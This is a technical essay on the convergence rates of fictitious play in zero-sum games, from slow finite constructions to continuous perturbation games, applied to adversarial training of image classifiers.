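Nine of the ten actions form three copies of rock-paper-scissors, joined by small payoffs of at most 1/12. Playing in one copy slowly raises the totals in the next copy and lowers those in the third. In phase $k$, both players stay in one copy for $108k^2+596k+658$ rounds, until the next copy's totals overtake that copy's, and the highest total rises by about $4k+17$. After $k$ phases, about $36k^3$ rounds have passed and the highest total is about $2k^2$, so the gap is about $0.37\,t^{-1/3}$. In Wang's simulation, the gap was $0.36\,t^{-1/3}$.

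Convergence is slow because play in each copy keeps undoing progress made in the others. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the runs lengthen steadily and the players switch less and less often. Here, the relative totals within a copy have partly returned to their earlier values each time play comes back to it, so the runs are short for such a late stage of the game. The frequent switches make the unscaled gap grow faster.

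Both players choose the tenth action only in the first round, when they have no history and every action ties. Its payoffs set the initial totals and include small offsets that prevent all later ties.

Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono extended this in November 2026 to arbitrarily slow polynomial rates. For every integer $k\ge2$ they construct a game with $(k+1)^2-5$ actions per player in which the gap is of order $t^{-1/k}$, again with no ties after a prescribed first round. So no single polynomial rate $t^{-\gamma}$ with $\gamma>0$ holds for all finite games, even if the constant in front may depend on the game, because any $k>1/\gamma$ gives a counterexample.

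They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They developed the construction in exchanges with ChatGPT and Gemini, which first produced a game with rate $t^{-1/4}$. A team at Google obtained a similar result with an AI system called Cogentic.

### How the 2026 construction works

The construction starts from rock-paper-scissors and repeatedly turns a game with rate $t^{-1/k}$ into a larger one with rate $t^{-1/(k+1)}$. A phase is one cycle of three runs. Phase $q$ takes about $9q$ rounds and raises the highest total by 1. When rock-paper-scissors is played on its own, play moves through phases 1, 2, 3 and so on, which gives the usual rate of $t^{-1/2}$.

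In the larger game, stage $q$ consists of phases $q$ to $2q-1$, followed by a reset. The phases take on the order of $q^2$ rounds and raise the highest total by $q$. The differences between the totals are then those of phase $2q$, but the next stage has to begin with phase $q+1$. The reset takes another order of $q^2$ rounds, restores the differences for phase $q+1$, and leaves all the totals higher. After $q$ stages, the highest total is therefore of order $q^2$ and the number of rounds $t$ is of order $q^3$, so the gap is of order $1/q$, or $t^{-1/3}$.

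All payoffs are fixed before play begins, so the best responses themselves have to trigger the reset at the right moment. Two groups of new actions achieve this:

- An endpoint action has a total that stays just below the leader's until the last phase of the stage is complete and then edges ahead. The players use it once, which brings the first reset action to the top.
- The reset actions come in an early and a late group, with $k+1$ actions in each. Playing the early ones lowers the totals of all the old actions, so that none of them can take over too soon. Playing the late ones raises those totals to the pattern that the next stage needs.

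The difficulty is that the two players have identical roles, so the payoff of action $i$ against $j$ is minus that of $j$ against $i$. The payoffs that determine how the reset actions change the old actions' totals therefore also determine how the old actions change the reset actions' totals. These payoffs must restore the old pattern during a reset and keep the reset actions out of play during the next stage, whatever the value of $q$. Most of the proof shows that one fixed matrix can do both.

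Each enlargement from $k$ to $k+1$ adds $2k+3$ actions, and a single setup action at the end supplies the starting totals. Wang's design used three copies of the smaller game, so repeating it directly would make the number of actions grow exponentially with $k$. With only one copy, the number grows quadratically.

| $k$ | Actions per player | Rate of the gap | Robinson's bound for this size | Rounds for a gap of 0.01, ignoring constants |
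|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | $t^{-1/2}$ | $t^{-1/6}$ | $10^4$ |
| 3 | 11 | $t^{-1/3}$ | $t^{-1/20}$ | $10^6$ |
| 4 | 20 | $t^{-1/4}$ | $t^{-1/38}$ | $10^8$ |
| 8 | 76 | $t^{-1/8}$ | $t^{-1/150}$ | $10^{16}$ |

The last column assumes that the gap is exactly $t^{-1/k}$. The real constants are far from 1, so these figures are better read as the factor by which the number of rounds must grow to shrink the gap by a factor of 100, once the gap is shrinking at its long-run rate.

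The slow long-run rate can take a very long time to appear. With payoffs scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the 11-action game has a long-run gap of about $3.2\times10^{-11}\,t^{-1/3}$. The setup action has payoffs some 400,000 times larger than any others, so the gap is 2 after the first round and then falls almost exactly like $2/t$, reaching 0.01 after about 200 rounds. The $t^{-1/3}$ term becomes dominant only after roughly $10^{16}$ rounds, when the gap is around $10^{-16}$. In the 20-action game, the first stage alone takes about $10^{67}$ rounds. To check the rates numerically, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono had to group long stretches of predictable play and process each in one step.

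These games are therefore easy to solve to an accuracy of 0.01. Their extreme payoffs come from cautious choices in the proof, and slow games with more ordinary payoffs may well exist. Wang's game, scaled in the same way, enters its slow regime when the gap is still a few ten-thousandths.

### Faster relatives of fictitious play

Much of the slowness comes from playing in discrete rounds. While neither player switches actions, the unscaled gap is constant and the duality gap falls like $1/t$. The unscaled gap rises at a switch because a player must play each action for a whole round, and so continues with the old action past the point where another becomes better.

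In continuous-time fictitious play the players adjust at every instant, so they do not overshoot. Christopher Harris proved in 1998 that the gap then falls like $1/t$ in every finite zero-sum game. For matching pennies with the opening used earlier, that would mean a gap of 0.002 at time 1,000, compared with 0.046 after 1,000 discrete rounds. The games above show that the discrete version does not converge at this rate, although Harris believed it would.

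In *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, Markakis and Santorinaios (2026) try to recover the $1/t$ rate by changing the step size. In each round, their method, Almost Greedy Fictitious Play, searches for the weight on the newest action that makes the next duality gap smallest, instead of using the fixed weight $1/(t+1)$. Both players use the same weight.

The weight must be at least some small $\delta$, because a fully greedy version can get stuck. In rock-paper-scissors, if both players start with rock, the best first step leads to one third rock and two thirds paper. Paper and scissors are then equally good responses. If the tie-breaking rule picks paper, any further step increases the gap, so the greedy weight is zero and play stops. In the first experiment, rounding errors pushed the players past this point by chance, which led to the idea of adding a minimum step deliberately.

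Markakis and Santorinaios state a convergence rate of order $1/(\kappa T)$ after $T$ rounds, down to an error of order $\sqrt{\delta/\kappa}$. The number $\kappa$ depends on the game and is defined through the ratio of the best response's lead over the runner-up to the duality gap. They could not bound $\kappa$. Their proof also requires the ratio to stay above $\kappa$ throughout, but they define $\kappa$ as the ratio's largest value. The smallest value over all strategy pairs can be zero, since the lead vanishes near a tie even when the gap is large. It is therefore safest to read the theorem as conditional on play staying away from such near-ties.

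The experiments are more encouraging. In random games with 50 and 500 actions per player, the gap fell roughly like $n/T$ until it reached the floor set by $\delta$. Reaching a gap of $10^{-4}$ in a 50-by-50 game took just over 4 seconds, compared with about 195 seconds for ordinary fictitious play. But the step-size search tests about 50 weights per round, and each test needs the best responses to a new pair of mixtures. These tests are fast when the whole payoff matrix is in memory, but with neural networks each one could require a new attack and a new training run.

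Another option is smoothing, in which each player moves gradually towards a mixture that favours good responses without putting all the weight on the best one. Faizal, Ozdaglar and Wainwright (2024) analyse this in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Best-Response Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Matrix Games*. If the players can see each other's mixed strategies, the gap falls below $\varepsilon$ in every finite zero-sum game within about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, which is Karlin's rate. If they see only their own payoffs, the bound grows to slightly more than $1/\varepsilon^8$ rounds.

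### What remains open

Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono leave two questions open. The first is how slowly play can converge for a given number of actions when the players break ties by a fixed rule. In their games with $n$ actions, the exponent in the convergence rate shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, whereas in Robinson's bound it shrinks like $1/n$, and nobody knows whether a game without contrived ties can be as slow as Robinson's bound allows. The second is which properties of a payoff matrix guarantee Karlin's rate, since the diagonal and rock-paper-scissors families are only special cases. Markakis and Santorinaios add that Karlin's conjecture is still open for random games, where simulations support it.

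None of these results measures how fast fictitious play converges between classifiers and attackers. The slow games are worst cases, with payoffs chosen to time the resets precisely. A table of losses from trained networks seems unlikely to have this structure by accident, but no theorem rules it out. Among the favourable results, the diagonal case would apply if each attack fooled only one classifier, but real attacks often fool several. For a finite list of classifiers and attacks, one can compute every loss, run fictitious play on the resulting matrix and see how quickly the gap falls.

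## Continuous perturbation sets: when a value exists and fictitious play reaches it

Extending Robinson's theorem to an attacker with a continuum of perturbations requires showing first that the game has a value and then that fictitious play approaches it.

### Games without a value

Suppose two players each name a positive integer, and whoever names the larger receives 1 from the other. Whatever mixed strategy the row player uses, the column player can name a number so large that the row player almost never exceeds it. The row player therefore cannot guarantee anything better than −1. By the same reasoning, the column player cannot guarantee losing less than 1. These guarantees differ by 2, so the game has no value.

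Fictitious play still runs in this game, because any finite history has a largest number, and every number above it is a best response. If both players start with 1 and always choose the smallest best response, they both name 1, then 2, then 3, and every round is a tie. But after any number of rounds, each player could gain 1 by naming a number larger than any in the opponent's record, so the duality gap stays at 2.

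The trouble here is that the integers go on forever. Irving Glicksberg proved in 1952 that a zero-sum game has a value in mixed strategies if both action sets are compact and the payoff is continuous. In a finite-dimensional space, compact means closed and bounded, so the set includes its own boundary and does not run off to infinity. Adam, Horčík and colleagues (2020), in *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games*, use the name "continuous game" for any game that meets these conditions. A mixed strategy is now a probability distribution over a continuum, and Glicksberg's theorem states that

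$$\max_{p}\min_{q}\;\mathbb E_{x\sim p,\,y\sim q}\,u(x,y)\;=\;\min_{q}\max_{p}\;\mathbb E_{x\sim p,\,y\sim q}\,u(x,y).$$

The same conditions guarantee that every mixed strategy has a pure best response, which fictitious play requires in every round. A best response exists because a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum and minimum.

Compact action sets alone do not guarantee that a game has a value. In 1957 Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe published a game in which the first player picks $x$ and the second picks $y$, both from $[0,1]$. The first player loses 1 if $x<y<x+\tfrac12$, breaks even if $y=x$ or $y=x+\tfrac12$, and wins 1 otherwise. The first player can guarantee an expected payoff of no more than 1/3, but the second cannot hold that payoff below 3/7. Both action sets are compact, but the payoff is discontinuous along the lines $y=x$ and $y=x+\tfrac12$.

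When the payoff is continuous, a fine grid can replace the continuum. The grid game is finite, so it has a value, and if moving an action to the nearest grid point never changes the payoff by more than $\eta$, whatever the opponent does, that value is within $\eta$ of the original game's. When the payoff has jumps, this approximation can fail. Aspect and Ewerhart, in *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game*, found that as the grid becomes finer, the values of the finite games can approach a limit outside the interval from 1/3 to 3/7, which misrepresents what the players of the infinite game can guarantee.

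An optimal strategy in a continuous game may have to spread its probability over uncountably many actions, and a defender could not store that many networks. But for any $\varepsilon>0$, each player has a strategy that uses finitely many actions and comes within $\varepsilon$ of the value. Sorin (2021) states a general form of this result in *Dynamics in Games*. A defender who accepts a small error therefore needs only finitely many classifiers, although the theorem does not bound how many.

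### Does adversarial training meet the conditions?

Compactness is easy to check on the attacker's side. The usual perturbation set contains every shift of at most $\varepsilon$ per pixel, including exactly $\varepsilon$, so it is closed and bounded. It remains compact if the attacker must also keep pixel values in the legal range. The set is much larger if the attacker chooses a separate perturbation for each training image, but it is still compact. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, it has about 154 million coordinates, each confined to a closed interval. The attacker's action becomes a function on infinitely many inputs only when the inputs come from a continuous distribution, and that case needs a more delicate argument.

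The defender's weights, by contrast, can in principle be any real numbers. Suppose a network classifies every perturbed training image correctly. Doubling the weights of its last layer makes it more confident in those correct answers and lowers the cross-entropy. Each further doubling lowers the loss again, so it approaches zero but never reaches it. The defender therefore has no best response, and Robinson's procedure cannot take its next step.

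Limiting the size of the weights fixes this, and so does weight decay, the common practice of adding a penalty $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss. A network whose weights are all zero gives every class the same probability, so with ten classes its cross-entropy is $\log 10\approx2.3$ for any image and any attack. Any network whose penalty alone exceeds 2.3 does worse than the zero network against every attack, so the defender can ignore all weights with $\lVert\theta\rVert^2>2.3/\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.0001$, the remaining weights form a closed ball of radius about 152. The penalty doesn't depend on the perturbation, so it doesn't affect the attacker's choices, and the game stays zero-sum if both players' payoffs include it.

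More general results cover unbounded action sets. *Solutions for Zero-Sum Two-Player Games with Noncompact Decision Sets and Unbounded Payoffs* (Feinberg, 2017) gives sufficient conditions for a value and optimal strategies to exist when the payoff is "inf/sup-compact". For the minimising player, this means roughly that the actions keeping the loss below any given level form a compact set, as they do with weight decay.

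The game can still have a value when the weights are unbounded. Sion's 1958 theorem, which Sorin presents, requires only one player's set to be compact. Applied to mixed strategies with the attacker's set as the compact one, it shows that the game has a value even if the defender can only approach the best guarantee. This result is less useful for fictitious play, which needs best responses or at least good approximations to them.

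Cross-entropy is continuous in both the weights and the perturbation for the usual network architectures, because each layer is continuous in its inputs and weights. It is also bounded on compact sets, as Robinson's argument requires.

The error rate is not continuous, because it jumps when an image crosses the boundary between two classes. If a tie between two classes counts as an error, the perturbations that fool a given network form a closed set, so the attacker has a best response, and Sion's theorem still gives the game a value. But the weights that misclassify a given perturbed image also form a closed set, so the weights that classify it correctly form an open one, and the defender may have no best response. If ties count as correct, the defender has a best response and the attacker may not. Either way, the game is not continuous, and a convergence theorem for continuous games covers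 training on cross-entropy but not on the error rate.

### Danskin's theorem

Three years after Robinson's paper, John Danskin proved that Brown's procedure converges for continuous games over compact sets. His proof, in *Fictitious play for continuous games* (1954), closely follows Robinson's. *Fictitious play for continuous games revisited* (Danskin, 1981) improves the presentation and generalises the result to allow inaccuracy in the successive maximisations and minimisations.

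This is the closest thing to a positive answer for adversarial training. The conclusion of Robinson's theorem holds without finite strategy sets if the perturbation set is closed, the weights are bounded and the loss is continuous. Allowing inaccuracy also matters, because PGD only approximates the attacker's maximum. In practice, it matters a lot how much inaccuracy is tolerable and whether it has to vanish over time.

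Convergence does not guarantee a useful speed. Robinson's bound gives no rate for a continuum. Every finite game is technically a continuous game, since a finite set is compact and any function on it is continuous. The slow finite games of Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono therefore also rule out a single polynomial rate for all continuous games.

The theorem seems to have attracted little notice in machine learning. Adam and colleagues wrote in 2020 that not much was known about the convergence of fictitious play in general continuous games. They compared it with the double oracle algorithm, which keeps a list of the actions found so far, solves the finite game between the two lists exactly, and adds each player's best response to that solution. One of their test games has both players choosing from [−1, 1], with payoff

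$$u(x,y)=5xy-2x^2-2xy^2-y .$$

At equilibrium, the first player always chooses 0.2, while the second chooses 1 with probability 0.78 and −1 with probability 0.22. The value is −0.48. Fictitious play approached this value much more slowly than the double oracle algorithm did.

In a second game, with an oscillating payoff, the double oracle algorithm found a strategy for the first player that uses four actions. Fictitious play appeared to approach a smooth distribution with peaks at those same four points. Early best responses stay in the record forever, and later ones land near them but seldom exactly on them, so the record grows into a long list of nearly identical actions. This does not contradict Danskin. In both games, Adam and colleagues also searched for best responses on a uniform grid, so the computer was playing a large finite game.

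### A worked example

A small game shows how play develops on a continuum. The defender chooses a number $\theta$ and the attacker a number $\delta$, both in [−1, 1], and the loss is $(\theta-\delta)^2$. The defender wants $\theta$ close to $\delta$, and the attacker wants them far apart.

If the defender chooses $\theta=0$, the loss is at most 1. If the attacker chooses $\delta=1$ and $\delta=-1$ equally often, the expected loss is

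$$\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2+\tfrac12(\theta+1)^2=\theta^2+1,$$

which is at least 1 for every $\theta$. The value is therefore 1. The defender's optimal strategy is a single action, while the attacker has to randomise, since a defender who could predict $\delta$ would copy it and suffer no loss at all.

Fictitious play is easy to compute here. The number that minimises the average squared distance to the attacker's past choices is their average, so the defender plays $\theta_{t+1}=\bar\delta_t$. The attacker maximises the average of $(\theta_k-\delta)^2$ over past rounds, which equals

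$$\delta^2-2\delta\,\bar\theta_t+\text{a constant}.$$

This curve bends upwards, so its highest point is at one end of the interval. The attacker plays −1 if $\bar\theta_t$ is positive and +1 if it is negative. Here are the first eight rounds when both players start at 1, with the bounds on the value given by best responses to each player's record.

| Round | $\theta$ | $\delta$ | Average of $\theta$ | Average of $\delta$ | Lower bound on value | Upper bound on value |
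|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.89 | 3.00 |
| 4 | −1/3 | −1 | 0.42 | −0.50 | 0.75 | 2.36 |
| 5 | −1/2 | −1 | 0.23 | −0.60 | 0.64 | 1.94 |
| 6 | −3/5 | −1 | 0.09 | −0.67 | 0.56 | 1.64 |
| 7 | −2/3 | −1 | −0.01 | −0.71 | 0.49 | 1.48 |
| 8 | −5/7 | 1 | −0.10 | −0.50 | 0.75 | 1.66 |

The defender's average drops quickly towards 0, but the attacker's takes longer. The attacker keeps choosing −1 until the defender's average changes sign in round 7. As in matching pennies, the runs get longer while their effect on the averages shrinks. The attacker plays +1 in rounds 8 to 21, −1 in rounds 22 to 43, and +1 in rounds 44 to 73. At the ends of these runs, the attacker's average is 0.43, −0.30 and 0.23.

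After 100 rounds, the averages are 0.016 for the defender and −0.10 for the attacker, who has chosen +1 in 45% of rounds, and the duality gap is 0.11. After 1,000 rounds, the averages are 0.002 and 0.036, and the gap is 0.016. The gap has fallen by a factor of between six and seven, compared with about three in matching pennies over the same rounds. The defender can adjust $\theta$ by small amounts, so it overshoots less than a player who must switch between two actions.

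The defender's record approaches the optimal strategy in a weaker sense than it would in a finite game. The optimal action is exactly 0, but the defender plays it only five times in the first 100 rounds, in rounds 3, 13, 31, 57 and 91. The other choices gather around 0, and because the loss is continuous, they do nearly as well. This is weak convergence, which means that the average of every continuous function over the record converges, even though the probability of any single number in the record may not. If the payoff had jumps, a choice near the optimal action might not do nearly as well.

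### Responding to the average action

In another natural version of fictitious play on a continuum, each player could average the opponent's past actions into a single action and respond to that instead of to their whole distribution. For example, the attacker would average past weight vectors into one network and attack only that network. This saves a great deal of memory and computation.

Hofbauer and Sorin (2006) studied this kind of process in *Best response dynamics for continuous zero-sum games*. According to Perkins and Leslie (2014), in *Stochastic fictitious play with continuous action sets*, the process converges to a global attractor of the corresponding continuous-time dynamics, which is a set that the dynamics approach from every starting point.

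When the loss $L(\theta,\delta)$ is convex in $\theta$ and concave in $\delta$, one can see directly why the equilibria attract the players. Let both players move continuously towards their current best responses, with $b$ the defender's best response to $\delta$ and $a$ the attacker's best response to $\theta$:

$$\dot\theta=b-\theta,\qquad \dot\delta=a-\delta .$$

The duality gap is $W=L(\theta,a)-L(b,\delta)$. The best responses $a$ and $b$ also change over time, but to first order this has no effect on $W$, because each is already optimal. Only the direct movement of $\theta$ and $\delta$ counts. A convex curve lies above its tangents and a concave curve lies below them, so

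$$\frac{d}{dt}L(\theta,a)\le L(b,a)-L(\theta,a),\qquad \frac{d}{dt}L(b,\delta)\ge L(b,a)-L(b,\delta).$$

Subtracting gives $\dot W\le -W$, so the gap shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-t}$. Fictitious play takes steps of size $1/t$ instead of moving at constant speed, which stretches the time scale, so the bound becomes order $1/t$. Sorin gives the argument for matrix games, where the payoff is linear in each player's strategy and both inequalities are equalities. The discrete process also converges, because its steps become small enough to follow the continuous path and the attraction corrects the remaining errors. Discretising can still slow convergence, as it does in the slow finite games.

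The worked example does not satisfy the concavity condition, since $(\theta-\delta)^2$ is convex in both variables. The two versions of fictitious play still produce the same moves, because each player's best response depends only on the opponent's average. Both averages tend to 0. If we take these averages as the solution, both players play 0 and the loss is 0 instead of 1, because 0 is the least harmful perturbation against the defender's optimal choice.

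Another paper on the average-action process, *A closed-measure approach to stochastic approximation* (2021), assumes that each player's best responses form a convex set, so that anything between two best responses is also a best response. The example violates this assumption because, when the defender's average is 0, the attacker's best responses are −1 and 1 but nothing in between.

Neural networks create the same problem for both players. The loss of a deep network is not convex in its weights, so averaging the weights of two good networks may produce a bad one. Averaging two effective perturbations may also produce no perturbation at all. The relevant guarantee for such games is Danskin's, in which players respond to the full record of past play. An attacker must then keep every past classifier, or an accurate summary of them, and compute each loss separately before averaging.

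### Randomised responses

Perkins and Leslie keep the full record but add randomness to the responses. In each round, a player draws an action from a probability density that favours good responses:

$$p(x)=\frac{\exp\big(r(x,\sigma)/\eta\big)}{\int_A \exp\big(r(z,\sigma)/\eta\big)\,dz}.$$

Here $r(x,\sigma)$ is the player's expected reward from action $x$ against the opponent's record $\sigma$, and $\eta>0$ sets the amount of noise. This is called the logit response. Almost all the probability lies near the best responses when $\eta$ is small, and the choice is close to uniform when $\eta$ is large. The same density maximises expected reward plus $\eta$ times entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, so the player acts as if it had a slight preference for variety.

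Perkins and Leslie prove that in a two-player zero-sum game, the players' records converge weakly, with probability one, to the set of logit equilibria, in which each player's strategy is the logit response to the other's. The theorem requires each action set to be a compact real interval and the rewards to be bounded and Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a change in an action changes the reward by at most a fixed multiple of that change.

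The interval condition is the serious restriction. Cross-entropy is Lipschitz on bounded sets of weights and perturbations for standard architectures. But an interval describes an attacker who chooses only one number, such as the brightness of a whole image. An attacker on CIFAR-10 chooses 3,072 numbers, and the defender chooses many more.

The noise can make the outcome more definite when a game has many equilibria. Perkins and Leslie give a continuous version of matching pennies, in which both players choose from [0, 1] and the first receives $(x-\tfrac12)(y-\tfrac12)$. Any strategy with mean 1/2 is optimal, so ordinary fictitious play can move among many optimal strategies. In the unique logit equilibrium, both players choose uniformly from the interval. In a simulation with $\eta=0.005$, the players' records approached this equilibrium after starting with one concentrated at 0 and the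 other at 1.

With fixed noise, however, a logit equilibrium is generally not an equilibrium of the original game. The quadratic example meets all the conditions of the theorem, and one can work out where play ends up. At the logit equilibrium the two densities are proportional to

$$\text{defender: } e^{-\theta^2/\eta},\qquad \text{attacker: } e^{\delta^2/\eta}\qquad\text{on }[-1,1].$$

The defender's choices form a bell curve around 0, while the attacker's are concentrated at the two ends, with some in between. If $\eta=0.1$, the best attack on this defender inflicts a loss of 1.05, and the best defence against this attacker has a loss of 0.89. The duality gap therefore stays at about 0.16, however long the players continue. With $\eta=0.01$, it stays at about 0.015. Ordinary fictitious play brings the gap below 0.16 within 100 rounds in this game, and its gap has no positive lower bound.

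A simple comparison bounds the cost of the noise in general. Let the reward change by at most $\ell$ times the change in the action, and let the interval have length $D$. Instead of the logit response, a player could choose uniformly from a short interval of length $w$ around the best action. That would give up at most $\ell w$ in reward, and its entropy would be $\log w$, compared with at most $\log D$ for any strategy. Since the logit response does at least as well on reward plus $\eta$ times entropy, it falls short of the best reward by at most

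$$\ell w+\eta\log\frac{D}{w}.$$

Setting $w=\eta/\ell$ gives a shortfall of at most $\eta\,(1+\log(\ell D/\eta))$ when $\eta\le\ell D$. So the equilibrium of the noisy game approaches that of the original as $\eta$ goes to zero, at least in payoff.

The comparison also works for a cube with $d$ coordinates if $\ell$ multiplies the largest change in any coordinate. Both entropies are $d$ times as large, and the bound becomes $\eta d\,(1+\log(\ell D/(\eta d)))$. The noise $\eta$ and the dimension $d$ enter only through their product, so a player would need to make $\eta$ 3,072 times smaller to have the same guarantee for a 3,072-number image as for a single number.

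## The cost of a very large or high-dimensional perturbation set

Although Robinson's theorem applies to digital images, it is worth very little in practice for perturbation sets as large as theirs.

### Counting perturbations

The earlier count of $17^{3072}\approx10^{3780}$ perturbations for a CIFAR-10 image is an upper limit. Clipping the perturbed values to the range from 0 to 255 removes some of these, because a value of 0 cannot be lowered. But even if all 3,072 values were 0 or 255, 9 options per value would remain, and $9^{3072}$ is about $10^{2931}$.

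Even if the defender had only two classifiers, halving Robinson's bound of order $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$ would require multiplying the number of rounds by a number with more than $10^{3779}$ digits.

A grid over a continuous perturbation set has the same problem. If the attacker may shift each number by any real amount up to $\varepsilon$, the perturbation set is a 3,072-dimensional cube. The coarsest grid, which uses only the corners, already has $2^{3072}\approx10^{925}$ points. Halving the spacing halves the error from moving to the nearest grid point but multiplies the number of points by about $10^{925}$.

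These figures may reflect the looseness of Robinson's bound more than the actual speed of fictitious play. If we copy each row of matching pennies a billion times, the best responses earn the same as before and the gap after each round is unchanged, but Robinson's bound becomes useless. Many of the $10^{3780}$ perturbations are likewise near-copies of each other. One might therefore hope for a better bound, or a better algorithm, that can handle any large game as long as best responses are available.

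### Why best responses are not enough

Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, showed that no such algorithm exists. They consider games with $N$ actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1. In constant time, each player can look up any single payoff or query an oracle for an exact best response to any mixed strategy of the opponent. Even so, some games take time of order $\sqrt N/\log^3N$ to solve to within 1/4.

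The proof uses a search problem that David Aldous studied in 1983. Each of the $N=2^d$ corners of a $d$-dimensional cube has a height, and every corner except the single highest one has a higher neighbour. Walking uphill always reaches the peak, but the path may be extremely long. For some arrangements of heights, any method must look up about $\sqrt N/\log^2N$ heights to find out whether the height of the peak is even or odd.

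Hazan and Koren turn this into a game in which both players name a corner. The column player receives 1 for naming the higher corner and 0 otherwise, except that if both name the peak, the column player receives 1/4 when its height is even and 3/4 when it is odd. Both players do best by naming the peak, so anyone who knows the value of the game to within less than 1/4 can tell whether the peak's height is even or odd.

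The best-response oracle gives little help here. Given a list of corners, it can return the highest corner among them and their neighbours. Unless the peak is already on the list, this corner beats every corner on the list, so it is a best response. Finding it takes only about $\log N$ neighbour look-ups for each corner on the list. An algorithm that solved the game after trying very few corners would therefore solve Aldous's problem with fewer look-ups than the problem requires.

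Fictitious play adds at most two corners to the record in each round, so in the worst of these games it needs at least about $\sqrt N/\log^3N$ rounds. For $N=10^{3780}$, $\sqrt N$ is $10^{1890}$. The equilibrium is a single action for each player, so all the difficulty is in finding it.

The result depends on the oracle breaking ties unhelpfully. Every corner higher than those on the list, including the peak, is an equally good response, and an oracle that returned the peak would end the search at once. Robinson's theorem holds however the players break ties, so a bound that covers all the cases of her theorem has to allow for unhelpful tie-breaking.

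Hazan and Koren also give an algorithm that nearly matches the lower bound, running in time of order $\sqrt N/\varepsilon^2$ up to logarithmic factors. Roughly, it tries about $\sqrt N$ actions at random, which probably include one near the end of the uphill path, and then follows the best responses from there. Without best-response oracles the time is of order $N$, so the oracles only reduce the dependence on $N$ to $\sqrt N$.

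Even with continuous losses, the time needed can grow exponentially with the dimension. Hazan and Koren place the $N$ actions at the corners of a cube and interpolate the losses between them, which gives losses on $[0,1]^d$ that change by at most the distance moved. A player who faces a sequence of such losses needs time of order $2^{d/2}$, up to a polynomial factor, to achieve low average regret. They state this bound for average regret below 1/2, but their construction divides the losses by $\sqrt d$, so their argument supports the bound only for average regret of order $1/\sqrt d$. For $d=3072$, $2^{d/2}$ is about $10^{462}$.

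### Few rounds, but a lot of work in each

A player can learn in far fewer rounds by keeping a weight for every action. The multiplicative weights method draws each action with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, it multiplies the weight of action $i$ by $e^{-\eta\,\ell_i}$, where $\ell_i$ is the loss the player would have incurred by playing $i$ and $\eta$ is a small step size. This is the logit response from the previous section, with noise that shrinks as the record of past play grows.

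The average regret falls below $\varepsilon$ after about $\log N/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. For $N=10^{3780}$ the logarithm is only about 8,700, so $\varepsilon=0.1$ takes about 870,000 rounds, ignoring constants. Halving the spacing of a grid multiplies $N$ by an enormous factor but adds only about 2,100 to the logarithm. However, every round updates $N$ weights, so the total work is at least of order $N/\varepsilon^2$.

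Only one player needs to do this if the other can respond to the current mixture. Suppose the defender has a fixed list of $n$ classifiers and uses multiplicative weights to choose a mixture $p_t$ in each round. The attacker then finds the best attack $\delta_t$ on $p_t$. Let $\bar p$ be the average of the defender's mixtures and $\bar q$ the record of attacks. Then

$$\max_\delta L(\bar p,\delta)\;\le\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T L(p_t,\delta_t)\;\le\;\min_f L(f,\bar q)+\varepsilon .$$

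The first inequality holds because no fixed attack does better against any $p_t$ than $\delta_t$ does, and the second because the defender's average regret is at most $\varepsilon$. The two ends are the terms of the duality gap, so the gap is at most $\varepsilon$. The number of rounds is of order $\log n/\varepsilon^2$, or about 230 for ten classifiers and $\varepsilon=0.1$, ignoring constants. This number does not depend on the size of the perturbation set, so a defender who only wants the best mixture of a few existing networks avoids the problem of this section, provided someone can find the best attack on each mixture.

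Richard Lipton and Neal Young showed in 1994 that each player has a near-optimal strategy that mixes only about $\log N/\varepsilon^2$ actions, where $N$ is the number of actions the opponent has. A defender who searches over all networks therefore needs to keep only about that many. The defender can draw $k$ classifiers at random from an optimal mixture and give them equal weight. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the chance that this sample does worse than the full mixture by more than $\varepsilon$ against a particular attack is at most $e^{-2k\varepsilon^2}$. The chance that this happens for at least one of $N$ attacks is at most $Ne^{-2k\varepsilon^2}$. This is below 1 once $k$ exceeds $\log N/(2\varepsilon^2)$, so some sample of that size does at most $\varepsilon$ worse than the full mixture against every attack.

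For a universal perturbation of CIFAR-10 images and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this comes to about 435,000 classifiers. An attacker who chooses a separate perturbation for each of the 50,000 training images has $N^{50{,}000}$ rules, but the sample needs only about 540 more classifiers. It is enough for the sample to match the full mixture on every pair of an image and a perturbation, and there are only $50{,}000\,N$ such pairs.

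In 0–1 games, the VC dimension can replace $\log N$. It is the largest number of actions on which the opponent's actions can produce every pattern of wins and losses, and it can be much smaller than $\log N$. *Online Learning and Solving Infinite Games with an ERM Oracle* (Assos, Attias and colleagues, 2023) uses this to shrink mixtures in infinite games, where $\log N$ would be infinite. But drawing from an optimal mixture requires knowing one, so these arguments show that a short list exists without showing how to find it.

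### Building up a short list

The double oracle algorithm from the previous section searches for such a list by repeatedly solving the game restricted to the actions found so far and adding best responses. Zhang and Sandholm (2024) report in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* that it typically needs only tens or hundreds of iterations to find strong strategies, even in games too large to enumerate. Versions that use deep reinforcement learning to approximate the best responses have succeeded in a form of Stratego and in StarCraft.

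One of Zhang and Sandholm's examples shows that a huge action set need not slow the search for an approximate equilibrium. One player picks a string of $k$ bits and the other tries to guess it. An exact equilibrium has to mix all $2^k$ strings, but the double oracle algorithm comes within $\varepsilon$ of equilibrium in about $1/\varepsilon$ iterations for any $k$, because mixing relatively few strings is enough to make a correct guess very unlikely.

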